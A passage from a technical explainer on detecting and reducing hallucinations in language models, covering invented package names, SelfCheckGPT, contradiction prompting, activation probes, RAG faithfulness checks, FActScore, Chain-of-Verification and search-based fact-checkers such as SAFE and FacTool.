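Asking a model whether a package exists can also miss errors where the name is real but doesn't refer to a package. Rust programmers call packages crates, and each crate contains modules. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) checked code from six 2025 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. They classed 22% of the crate references as invented, ranging from 16% for Gemini to 27% for Claude. About 45% of these were real modules that the code treated as crates. The most common was `thread`, which belongs to Rust's standard library. A model could reasonably answer that `thread` exists, which would leave the error in the code.

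The 22% figure is probably too high. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as `thashset` and `tu32`, apparently because of a fault in the program that extracted them. Some uses of `thread` may also be correct, because a program that imports `std::thread` can refer to it as `thread`.

Zheng and colleagues tried self-refinement on the three open models. They prompted each model to mark standard-library modules as such and to check the exact name of every crate, and allowed up to three new attempts. Hallucination rates fell by 2 to 3 points, for example from 21.9% to 18.7% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Retrieval changed the rates by less than 2 points, and made Qwen2.5-Coder slightly worse. The retrieval result differs sharply from what Djire and colleagues found for Rust, probably because Djire's team asked for a list of crates. Retrieved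 names help a model fill in a list, but they don't show it how to refer to a module inside a program.

### Changing the model

Another approach is to make the model less likely to invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained DeepSeek on answers without invented packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of HumanEval problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

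Liu, Zhao and colleagues change much less of the model. Their method, BOUND, finds the five components that most affect the choice between real and invented names, and adds small trainable parts to them. Training on 50 prompts then raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones and penalises other changes in the model's predictions. On new prompts asking for packages, the average rate fell from 44.2% to 15.3%. It fell much less when the models wrote code, from 26.2% to 22.8%.

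A hallucination rate of zero can also be misleading. Full retraining on the same prompts brought Llama-3.1's rate for installation commands to zero, but the model stopped naming real packages too.

### Allowing only registered names

PackMonitor gets to zero without this side effect by restricting what the model can write. It watches the output until an installation command such as `pip install` begins. From then on, it blocks every token that could not lead to one of the 706,618 names in its copy of the PyPI list. If A is the set of tokens still allowed, and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability is

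$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model can end a package name only where a registered name ends. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five open models and found no invented packages, but responses took 7% to 28% longer. HumanEval scores did not change, unsurprisingly, because those tasks ask for functions, not installation commands.

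The restriction guarantees that a name is on the list, but the package may still be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) describes a request for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files. A model may suggest `tabula` instead of the right package, `tabula-py`. `tabula` exists on PyPI, but it only formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

Blocking invented names can even make this mistake more likely. Suppose that after writing `tabula`, a model gives probability 0.6 to continuing with an unregistered ending such as `-pdf`, 0.3 to stopping and 0.1 to `-py`. Once PackMonitor blocks the unregistered ending, the probability of stopping at `tabula` rises to 0.75. The most likely result is then that an unrelated package installs normally, rather than a failed installation that would at least have alerted the user.

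In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package names suggested by locally run coding models. About half of them existed on PyPI, including `skimage`, though the usual package is `scikit-image`.

PackMonitor also doesn't cover packages named in requirements files or in the configuration of automated builds, and it doesn't check whether a package's version works with the rest of the program. Registered packages aren't necessarily safe either, since an attacker's package joins the list as soon as it is registered. A shorter list of approved packages would reduce this risk, but someone would have to maintain it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that current models suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware. The registries have since removed those packages, but PackMonitor would have allowed them if its list had been copied while they were online.

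## How can a model check free text that it has written?

A package registry lists which packages exist, but there is no similar reference for checking whether a biography or a summary is right. Free text also can't be run like code, and many different versions would be acceptable. A model checking its own text without outside help therefore has to adapt the signals used for short answers to longer text.

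### Comparing a passage with other samples

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, is a consistency check for long text. Semantic entropy groups short answers by meaning, but two whole passages about the same person almost never mean the same thing. SelfCheckGPT therefore works sentence by sentence. The model first writes the passage that the user will see. It then writes N further passages from the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words. The checker compares each sentence of the first passage with each further passage and records a mismatch score between 0 and 1. The final score for sentence i is the average:

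$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ij}$$

Here x_ij is the mismatch between sentence i and sample j. A high average suggests that the model made the sentence up.

Variants of the method differ in how they compare a sentence with the samples. One measures the sentence's similarity to the closest sentence in each sample. Another writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and tests whether the samples lead to the same answers. A third counts words across all the passages, rather than averaging separate comparisons, and looks for words in the sentence that the samples rarely use. The entailment variant uses a small classifier to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence.

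The prompt variant asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "No" scores 1, and an unclear reply scores 0.5. For example, if a passage about an invented engineer contains the sentence "Hargreaves was born in Leeds in 1931", and the model writes five more passages, the prompt variant asks whether each of the five supports that sentence.

| Sample | What it contains | Reply | Score |
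|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in Leeds in 1931 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Born in York in 1931 | No | 1 |
| 3 | Grew up in Leeds, aged 20 in 1951 | Unclear | 0.5 |
| 4 | Born in Leeds in 1934 | No | 1 |
| 5 | Only her career | No | 1 |

The sentence scores 3.5/5, or 0.7. The fifth sample doesn't contradict the sentence but still counts against it, because the question is about support. A true but minor detail can therefore get a high score because most samples leave it out.

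### The biography experiment and later versions

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on passages that GPT-3 wrote about 238 people with Wikipedia articles. Annotators rated 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences as seriously wrong, 33.1% as slightly wrong and 27.0% as accurate. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.60 with three categories and 0.75 when both kinds of error counted as one.

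The experiment used 20 further samples per passage. Each passage had about eight sentences, so the prompt variant needed around 160 judgements to check one biography. The results also come from a single kind of text and an old model that got most of its sentences wrong.

*SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) repeated the test with newer models as judges, some of which reasoned step by step before answering. It also added a second test, built from 998 problems in a US mathematics competition, the AIME. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, and the checkers scored one of the five. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve, times 100, for picking out wrong text and for picking out accurate text. The first row shows what random scores would get, calculated from the share of each label.

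| Checker | Biographies: wrong | Biographies: accurate | Maths: wrong | Maths: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 73.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 | 13.7 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 14.9 |
| Entailment classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 | 87.6 | 17.5 |
| Prompt, GPT-3.5 | 93.4 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 57.0 |
| Prompt with reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6 | 70.3 | 91.8 | 24.9 |
| Prompt with reasoning, GPT-4o | 94.1 | 75.0 | 94.9 | 30.6 |

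On the biographies, a better judge mostly helped to identify the accurate sentences. The scores for detecting wrong maths solutions were just as good, but random scores would already get 86.3, and word counts did no better than random. The drop from biographies to maths is clearer in the correlation between the checker's scores and the human ratings, which for GPT-4o with reasoning fell from 0.76 to 0.31. GPT-4o had written the maths solutions, yet it was worse than GPT-3.5 at recognising the correct ones.

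Other versions change what the checker compares. *SAC3*, described in the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), rewords the question and also puts it to a second model, to expose errors that one model repeats every time it gets the same question. The survey reports that SAC3 outperformed SelfCheckGPT. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) looks for inconsistencies about a text's key facts. Its comparison may understate what SAC3 can do, because limited computing power restricted SAC3 to two reworded questions, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples.

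### Prompting for a contradiction

Comparing whole passages is wasteful because most samples don't mention the detail in question. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the model write about the same detail twice. In one example, ChatGPT began a description of the computer scientist William T. Freeman and then wrote that he was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. A small program split this sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, then removed the object. ChatGPT then received the start of the description and "(He; was born; _)" to complete, and wrote that he was born in 1960.

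Next, a model reads the two sentences with the text that came before them. It explains whether they conflict, then answers yes or no. The two birth years conflict, so at least one is wrong. Both are wrong here, because Freeman was born in 1957.

The gap controls how much freedom the model has. When Mündler and colleagues asked only for the next sentence, the model often wrote about something else. When asked to rephrase the original sentence, it tended to keep the same meaning, including any error.

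They tested the method on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, written by four models. It produced a real contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, the lowest share, and for 22.9% of those by Vicuna-13B, a small open model that had the highest. The table shows how well different models recognised the contradictions in ChatGPT's text.

| Model judging the pairs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
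| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 90.0% | 25.1% |

These figures measure how well the models found contradictions, not how well they found false sentences. If ChatGPT had given 1955 both times, the two answers would have matched and the error would not have counted as a miss. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can be consistently wrong.

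A contradiction also doesn't show which sentence is false. Annotators marked both sentences as non-factual in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, though they also used that label for statements they couldn't support online. If ChatGPT flags 100 pairs and 84 really conflict, both sentences are wrong in about 53 pairs at that rate. If the original sentence is the wrong one in half of the other 31 conflicting pairs, about 69 of the 100 flagged sentences are wrong, plus any errors among the 16 pairs that don't conflict.

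The method can also edit the text to remove whatever the two sentences disagree about. The Freeman sentence became "William T. Freeman was born in the United States", which is less informative but no longer gives a false date. With ChatGPT as both writer and editor, this removed 89.5% of the contradictions.

Mündler and colleagues report that their detector clearly beat SelfCheckGPT, but they compared it only with the word-count, similarity and question-answering variants, not with the entailment and prompt variants, which were the strongest. Checking a description with their method also took 79 times as many tokens as writing it, partly because every prompt repeats the text so far.

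### Turning open text into a choice

Token probabilities are easier to interpret when the model has to choose between labelled options. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, use this to score open-ended answers. The model writes several candidate answers, and a prompt lists them as options A, B, C and so on. Each answer is then scored by the probability the model gives its letter, so the answer's length and wording no longer affect the score directly.

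A plain multiple-choice question creates two new problems. If two candidates are both right, they split the probability, so each looks doubtful. If all the candidates are wrong, the model still has to prefer one, and that one can score high. Adding the option "None of the above" helps with the second problem, because the model can assign probability to it instead of to a wrong answer. Kapikiran and colleagues later used the same option in their tests of small models.

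The hybrid version uses the multiple-choice question only to select an answer. It then scores that answer by its P(True) minus the probability of "None of the above". For example, if the model prefers option B and gives it a P(True) of 0.8, the score is 0.7 when "None of the above" has a probability of 0.1, but only 0.3 when that probability is 0.5, even though the model still prefers B.

The self-evaluation scores worked better than likelihood on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. On TL;DR, a set of online posts to summarise, they were close to chance at separating good summaries from bad ones. One likely reason is that summaries by the same model differ more in emphasis and completeness than in a single checkable fact, so several can be partly right.

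### Estimating the risk before writing

All these checks need finished text, but Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from the request alone whether a model's response would contain a hallucination. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, they trained a small neural network on the hidden state of Llama 2 7B at the last token of the request. If the network predicts a hallucination, a system could search for documents before the model starts to write.

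The requests came from more than 700 data sets covering 15 kinds of task, including summarisation, translation and dialogue. The predictor was right 84.3% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 96.0% for converting numbers, 89.0% for summaries, 82.6% for question answering and 76.9% for translation. Asking Llama 2 whether it could respond accurately worked much less well, because it tended to answer yes to everything. The predictor took 0.05 seconds per request, while generating a response of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds.

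These accuracies depend on labels that no human checked. Ji and colleagues used three automatic measures to compare each response with a reference answer, and in some cases with the source text. The first tested whether the reference implied the response, the second counted shared wording, and the third used questions and answers. They labelled a response faithful if it passed the first test and scored above the median on the other two measures, and hallucinated if it failed the first and scored below the median on the other two. They left responses with mixed results unlabelled, which probably removed many of the hard cases.

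Free text is especially hard to judge by comparing it with a reference. Title generation had the highest "hallucination" rate of all the tasks, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single standard answer. A good headline that shares few words with the reference could easily be labeled a hallucination. For such tasks, the predictor may have learned to recognize requests that allow many different responses.

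Much of the signal also seems to come from the request rather than the model. When Ji and colleagues used the hidden states of another model, Mistral 7B, to predict Llama 2's errors, accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.4% on summaries and from 82.6% to 81.0% on questions. The predictor transferred poorly between tasks, and one trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering.

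### Marking invented details as they appear

A long answer usually mixes true and false details, so a single warning before the answer begins can't show which details are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model produces it, to detect invented entities such as names, dates, quantities and citations. Because an entity has a clear start and end in the text, the probe can flag it before the model finishes the sentence.

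Training such a probe requires text with a label on every entity. The researchers used LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Several open models answered them. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and marked each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two both counted as hallucinated. The researchers discarded any entity Claude returned that didn't appear word for word in the answer, since the labelling model can hallucinate too.

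The researchers checked Claude's labels in two ways. A person independently labelled 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%), but it also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out from unchanged text. At that rate, if 70 entities were correct and 30 were invented, Claude would label about 11 of the correct ones "hallucinated", which is more than a quarter of all such labels. The probes may therefore have partly learned to predict which details Claude couldn't confirm.

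The basic probe is again a logistic regression, here applied to every token's hidden state from a layer near the end of the network. It gives token i a probability p_i of belonging to a hallucination, and the score of an entity s is the highest p_i among its tokens. The maximum is useful because an error often sits in one token. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. Training therefore combines two penalties:

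$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label y, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The first sum treats every token separately, with a weight a_i of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second sum requires only one token of an invented entity to score high, but every token of a correct entity to score low. During training, ω increases from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then increasingly from the most informative token in each entity.

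A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also adds small trainable parts to the model's earlier layers. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. To measure semantic entropy in long text, the researchers cut off the answer just before each entity and sampled ten continuations.

| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Basic probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
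| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The first two methods, perplexity and token entropy, use only the probabilities from the original answer. Perplexity measures how unlikely the chosen token was, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Both methods and semantic entropy do worse on long answers, probably because a long text can continue in many correct ways. For example, ten samples might continue "She later worked in" with ten different cities where she did work, and the spread would look like guessing.

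Training on long text was important. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, basic probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text. When tested on short answers, the probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short answers.

### Simply asking the model

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether the model could find its hallucinations without a probe. After the model answered, they quoted one sentence back to it and asked for a yes or no on whether that sentence contained a hallucination. The full conversation stayed in the model's context, so it could identify who "she" was or what a percentage referred to. They used only sentences whose labelled entities were either all supported or all hallucinated.

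Asking the models gave AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on short TriviaQA answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one. The researchers had tried many prompts before settling on this one, and asking about individual entities worked worse than asking about sentences. Training the models on labelled examples of this exact question improved the results only slightly.

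Part of the drop may come from the tests. For TriviaQA, the researchers kept only questions that a model got right in all five tries or wrong in all five, which removed borderline cases. The long-text labels also contain Claude's mistakes. But the LoRA probe reached 0.90 on labels of the same kind, so label errors can't account for most of the gap. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about errors that the model's yes-or-no answers don't convey.

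It isn't clear whether this information is about the model's own state. A probe trained on one model also worked on text by the other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, even on text by smaller ones. The probes may mostly detect details that look wrong to the model reading them, whichever model wrote them.

The probes still miss too many hallucinations for unsupervised use. At a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities, the best probe catches about 72% of the invented ones on LongFact. In an answer with 80 correct entities and 20 invented ones, it would flag 8 correct ones and miss 5 or 6 invented ones. In another test, the probe stopped Llama 3.3 70B from answering short factual questions when any token scored too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer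 than 30% of those right. Reducing the errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

Some errors also contain no invented entity to flag. For example, a text might name the wrong scientist as having joined an academy in a given year, even though both the scientist and the academy exist. Claude sometimes handled this by marking the whole phrase, but the method doesn't reliably cover such errors.

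### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Summaries and answers based on retrieved documents have a different standard. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly by the text the model was given, not by outside knowledge or what the model remembers. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means supplying a model with retrieved documents before it answers.)

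Agreement among samples can't establish that a summary is faithful to its source document, because the check compares the model's outputs only with each other. Suppose a model summarizes a leaflet that gives 1933 as the year a bridge opened, while most of the model's training text gives 1932. The model may write 1932 in its summary and in all ten further samples. SelfCheckGPT would then score the sentence 0, the best possible result, even though it contradicts the leaflet. Supplying the leaflet for every sample doesn't help if the model ignores or misreads it in the same way each time.

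The opposite error is also likely with summaries. A long report contains far more facts than a summary can include, so different summaries include different facts. If a summary quotes a minor figure correctly but only one of ten other summaries mentions it, the prompt variant gives that sentence a score of 0.9, which wrongly suggests that the sentence is invented.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning when the document doesn't contain the answer. Mündler and colleagues tested this on questions about facts of varying popularity, with and without retrieved text. With the text, the share of answers flagged as contradictory fell from 18.2% to 12.7% for ChatGPT and from 38.0% to 21.5% for Llama 2. The remaining contradictions often occurred when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the crucial fact, so the models were presumably guessing.

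A more direct check replaces SelfCheckGPT's samples with the document, and has the model judge whether it supports each sentence. This takes one judgement per sentence instead of 20, and it uses evidence from outside the model.

A checker has to test whether the supplied text supports the answer, not just whether it contradicts it. *LatentAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor faithfulness from a model's internal activations, includes test cases where the supplied text contradicts the answer, cases where it covers a similar topic but comes from the wrong source, and cases where it contains only part of the evidence. A checker that looks only for contradictions could pass an answer in the last two kinds of case, because the text may not conflict with it. Obeso and colleagues' probes have a related weakness. Their labels came from web searches, so a correct date would count as supported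 even if it appeared nowhere in the supplied text.

An answer is harder to check against a long document because the evidence for one sentence may be in several places. RT4CHART, the system in *Retromorphic Testing*, splits the answer into claims and first compares each one with overlapping sections of the document. It then judges each claim again against the whole text, using the first result as guidance. The second check can matter when, for example, one section reports that a drug worked and a later section limits that finding to patients under 40.

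## How does a model fact-check its own claims?

When a user asks a chatbot who designed a bridge and supplies no document, the chatbot can check its answer only against what it remembers or what it looks up. Both approaches usually start by splitting the answer into atomic claims, because answers often mix true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't.

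### From a biography to a score

A checker splits the text into atomic claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops those that nobody could check, judges the rest and combines the verdicts. Suppose a model writes this biography of an invented engineer:

> Ruth Hargreaves was born in Leeds in 1931. She joined the county bridge office in 1954, a year after it won a national medal. In 1975 she became its chief engineer. Her footbridges are among the most beautiful in England.

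The rewriting step replaces "she" and "it" with names, because a claim like "she became its chief engineer" can't be looked up without knowing who and what the pronouns refer to. The checker drops the last sentence because it is an opinion. The table shows the remaining claims.

| Atomic claim | Reference page | Checker's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hargreaves was born in Leeds | Born in Leeds | Supported | Supported |
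| Hargreaves was born in 1931 | Born in 1931 | Supported | Supported |
| Hargreaves joined the county bridge office in 1954 | Joined in 1954 | Supported | Supported |
| Hargreaves won a national medal in 1953 | The office won the medal in 1953 | Not supported | Claim not in the biography |
| Hargreaves became the office's chief engineer in 1975 | Became deputy chief engineer in 1975 | Supported | Not supported |

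The medal claim is a splitting error. "It" meant the office, but the checker replaced it with "Hargreaves" and then rejected a claim that wasn't in the biography. The job title is a judging error because the checker overlooked the word "deputy".

The checker accepts four claims out of five, or 80%. Correct splitting and judging would also give 80%, because the two errors cancel out. But anyone who used these verdicts to edit the biography would delete the medal, which is real, and keep the wrong job title.

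FActScore is this percentage, averaged over many texts. For one response y,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where A_y is the list of atomic claims in the response, C is the chosen reference source, and the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the requests it answers.

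The formula assumes that support for a claim is never debatable, that the source doesn't contradict itself and that every claim matters equally. A wrong job title therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong birthplace. The score also doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less or by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

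Freelancers hired for the FActScore paper checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, 71.5%. All three did worse on rarer people and on facts that came later in the text. Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI reports an error rate on FActScore of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, without web browsing and 1.0% with it.

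### Judging claims from memory

The simplest memory check is to give the model one claim and ask "True or False?" Min and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT as the judge. It accepted 90.1% of the claims in biographies that ChatGPT had written, while human raters accepted 58.3%. ChatGPT must therefore have accepted at least three-quarters of the claims the raters rejected, though some of those may have been true but missing from Wikipedia. It also accepted 82.1% of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, where the raters accepted 42.5%, so a bias towards its own text doesn't explain the result.

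In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, write questions to test the facts in it, answer those questions from memory, and revise the draft to fit the answers. The questions ask for a fact rather than whether a claim is true. In one example, the model included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list.

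The answering step works better if the model can't see the draft. A language model chooses each word based on all the text in front of it, so a mistake in the draft makes the same mistake more likely in the answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together while the draft is visible. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, so one wrong answer can't influence the next. The fourth version adds a step before the revision, where the model compares each answer with the draft in a separate prompt.

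The table shows results for Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The first two columns give the percentage of listed names that were right, first for lists of people of a given profession born in a given city, then for harder lists based on Wikipedia categories.

| Method | Birthplace lists | Category lists | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: facts per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 55.9 | 16.6 |
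| Joint, draft visible | 29 | 15 | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Two-step, draft hidden | 36 | 21 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Factored, draft hidden | 32 | 22 | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | Not tested | Not tested | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. On the category lists, most of the improvement came from hiding it, since checking with the draft visible added only 3 points.

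Some of the improvement came from the model making fewer claims. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small, although it is more than a third of them. The trade-off was better for the biographies. Multiplying the score by the number of facts suggests that the best version removed about half of the unsupported facts, from 7.3 to 3.5 per text, and lost only about 0.5 supported facts per text.

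The method works because a model can often answer a narrow question about a fact that it got wrong in a longer answer. Only about 17% of the names on the draft birthplace lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. With the factored version, open questions also gave higher precision on the category lists than yes-or-no questions did (22% versus 19%). In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained, much as GPT-3.5 agreed when researchers told it that its code was right or wrong.

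These checks don't help if the model has learned the wrong fact, because it will give the same wrong answer even with the draft hidden. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this problem for engineering, where answers often depend on detailed and recently updated information.

### A direct test of self-detection

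Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested whether one question is enough for a model to spot a false sentence it wrote. They started from T-REx, a set of 26,803 Wikipedia sentences that each express a known fact. The facts cover 41 kinds of relation, such as a person's place of birth. For each sentence, the model wrote a true paraphrase, then a false version that changed one key phrase, such as "a musician from Scotland" to "a musician from Ireland". The researchers read 100 of GPT-3.5's paraphrases and 100 of its false versions and found that 99% were true or false as intended.

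The model then judged both sentences. The direct prompt contained the question "Does the input contain misinformation?" and required a yes or no. The reasoning prompt added an instruction to think step by step and worked examples that divided a sentence into parts and checked each in turn. Both prompts included ten examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo judged the full set, and Llama 3.1 70B judged a sample. All figures are percentages, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that were false.

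| Model | Direct: false caught | Direct: precision | Direct: accuracy | Reasoning: false caught | Reasoning: precision | Reasoning: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9 | 85.1 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 83.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3 | 86.8 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 84.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 89.2 | 78.9 |

Writing out the reasoning more than doubled the share of false sentences that the two GPT models caught. Kadotani and colleagues suggest that the model recalls relevant facts as it writes, then uses them in the verdict.

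With reasoning, GPT-3.5's precision fell by only 1.3 points, but judging from the figures, it rejected 11% of true sentences, up from 4%. Half of the test sentences were false, a far larger share than in most real text. If only 10 claims in 100 were false, GPT-3.5 with reasoning would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 10 true ones. In one case it rejected a correct sentence about the Dodge Nitro, a car made for the 2007 to 2012 model years, because its reasoning gave the production years as 2006 to 2011.

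Results depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 caught more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. The paper also gives an accuracy of 22% for the weakest topics, which would mean that GPT-3.5 rejected nearly nine in ten true sentences on them. That is hard to reconcile with the 11% of true sentences it rejected overall, and may be an error. When the researchers sorted the facts into 20 groups by how often people viewed the related Wikipedia pages, detection tended to rise with page views (rank correlation 0.57). They conclude that a model can detect hallucinations if it has enough knowledge of the subject.

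However, the model wrote these false sentences on request, while it could see the true version. Real hallucinations often concern facts the model doesn't know, so they are probably harder to catch. To test how realistic the planted errors were, Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the key phrase and had GPT-3.5 fill it in. When it filled the blank wrongly, its answer matched the planted error about 3% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the planted errors resemble real ones, but about 97% of the model's spontaneous errors were different from the planted ones.

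They had also removed every sentence with a pronoun, because the models tended to refuse to judge sentences when it was unclear who they were about. A checker for ordinary text can't leave those sentences out, so it depends on the rewriting step.

### Checking claims with a search engine

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) collects evidence before judging a claim. For a factual answer, ChatGPT extracts claims of at most 15 words and replaces pronouns with what they refer to. ChatGPT or GPT-4 writes two search queries for each claim, and a program sends them to Google and collects the short extracts in the results. The model then reads the extracts, reasons about the claim and labels it true or false.

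The same loop works on other material if the claims and tools change. For a maths solution, each calculation is a claim, and the model turns it into a line of Python that tests, for instance, whether 30 divided by 3 is 10. For a literature review, each claim is a title, a year and a list of authors, which a program looks up in Google Scholar. This can expose an invented paper, but it doesn't test whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. For code, the model writes three test inputs and three more solutions, and the majority output is treated as the right answer. Like CodeT, this check would miss a misreading shared by most of the solutions.

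Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses repeated searches to check a response. A model first splits the response into self-contained claims. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the extracts returned and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. A response with 12 claims needs 60 searches. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original version used GPT-3.5 as the model. SAFE also scored a response on whether it contained enough facts, which FActScore doesn't do.

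Search extracts are often too short to show whether a claim is true. SAFE may reject a true claim because the extract omits the table or footnote that supports it, or accept a false claim because an extract contains similar words. Fan and colleagues therefore built a checker that opens the full pages, including PDFs, and stops searching once it has enough evidence.

To provide a comparison for both checkers, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours on some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Working separately, the students read the cited papers and labelled each claim, then settled on a final set of labels. The checkers were scored against that final set. The table shows the percentage of claims on which each pair agreed.

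| Comparison | Does the cited work exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0 | 81.8 |
| Fan and colleagues' checker and the students | 97.0 | 87.9 |

Both checkers did as well as a second person at judging whether a work exists, but worse at judging whether it supports the claim, where they differed by about seven claims. The new checker's search fees for all ten answers came to $0.11. Including the cost of the model, it cost about a third as much as a web-searching OpenAI model that did the same job.

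### Whose judgement a search relies on

Search brings in outside evidence, but the model still chooses what to search for and interprets the results. The procedure counts as a self-check, aided by search, only if the model that wrote the answer also makes the final judgement. Fan and colleagues' checker used another model to make that judgement for most of the models they tested, so in those cases it wasn't a self-check.

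A search query can favour the claim being checked. Searching for "Ruth Hargreaves chief engineer" would tend to bring up pages with those words, including pages that call her deputy chief engineer. Searching for "Ruth Hargreaves career" doesn't suggest an answer. Open questions help Chain-of-Verification for a similar reason.

Min and colleagues' results show roughly how much evidence helps. ChatGPT accepted 90.1% of its own claims without relevant Wikipedia passages and 65.1% with them. The raters accepted 58.3%, so the passages closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between ChatGPT and the raters. Most of ChatGPT's remaining errors were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

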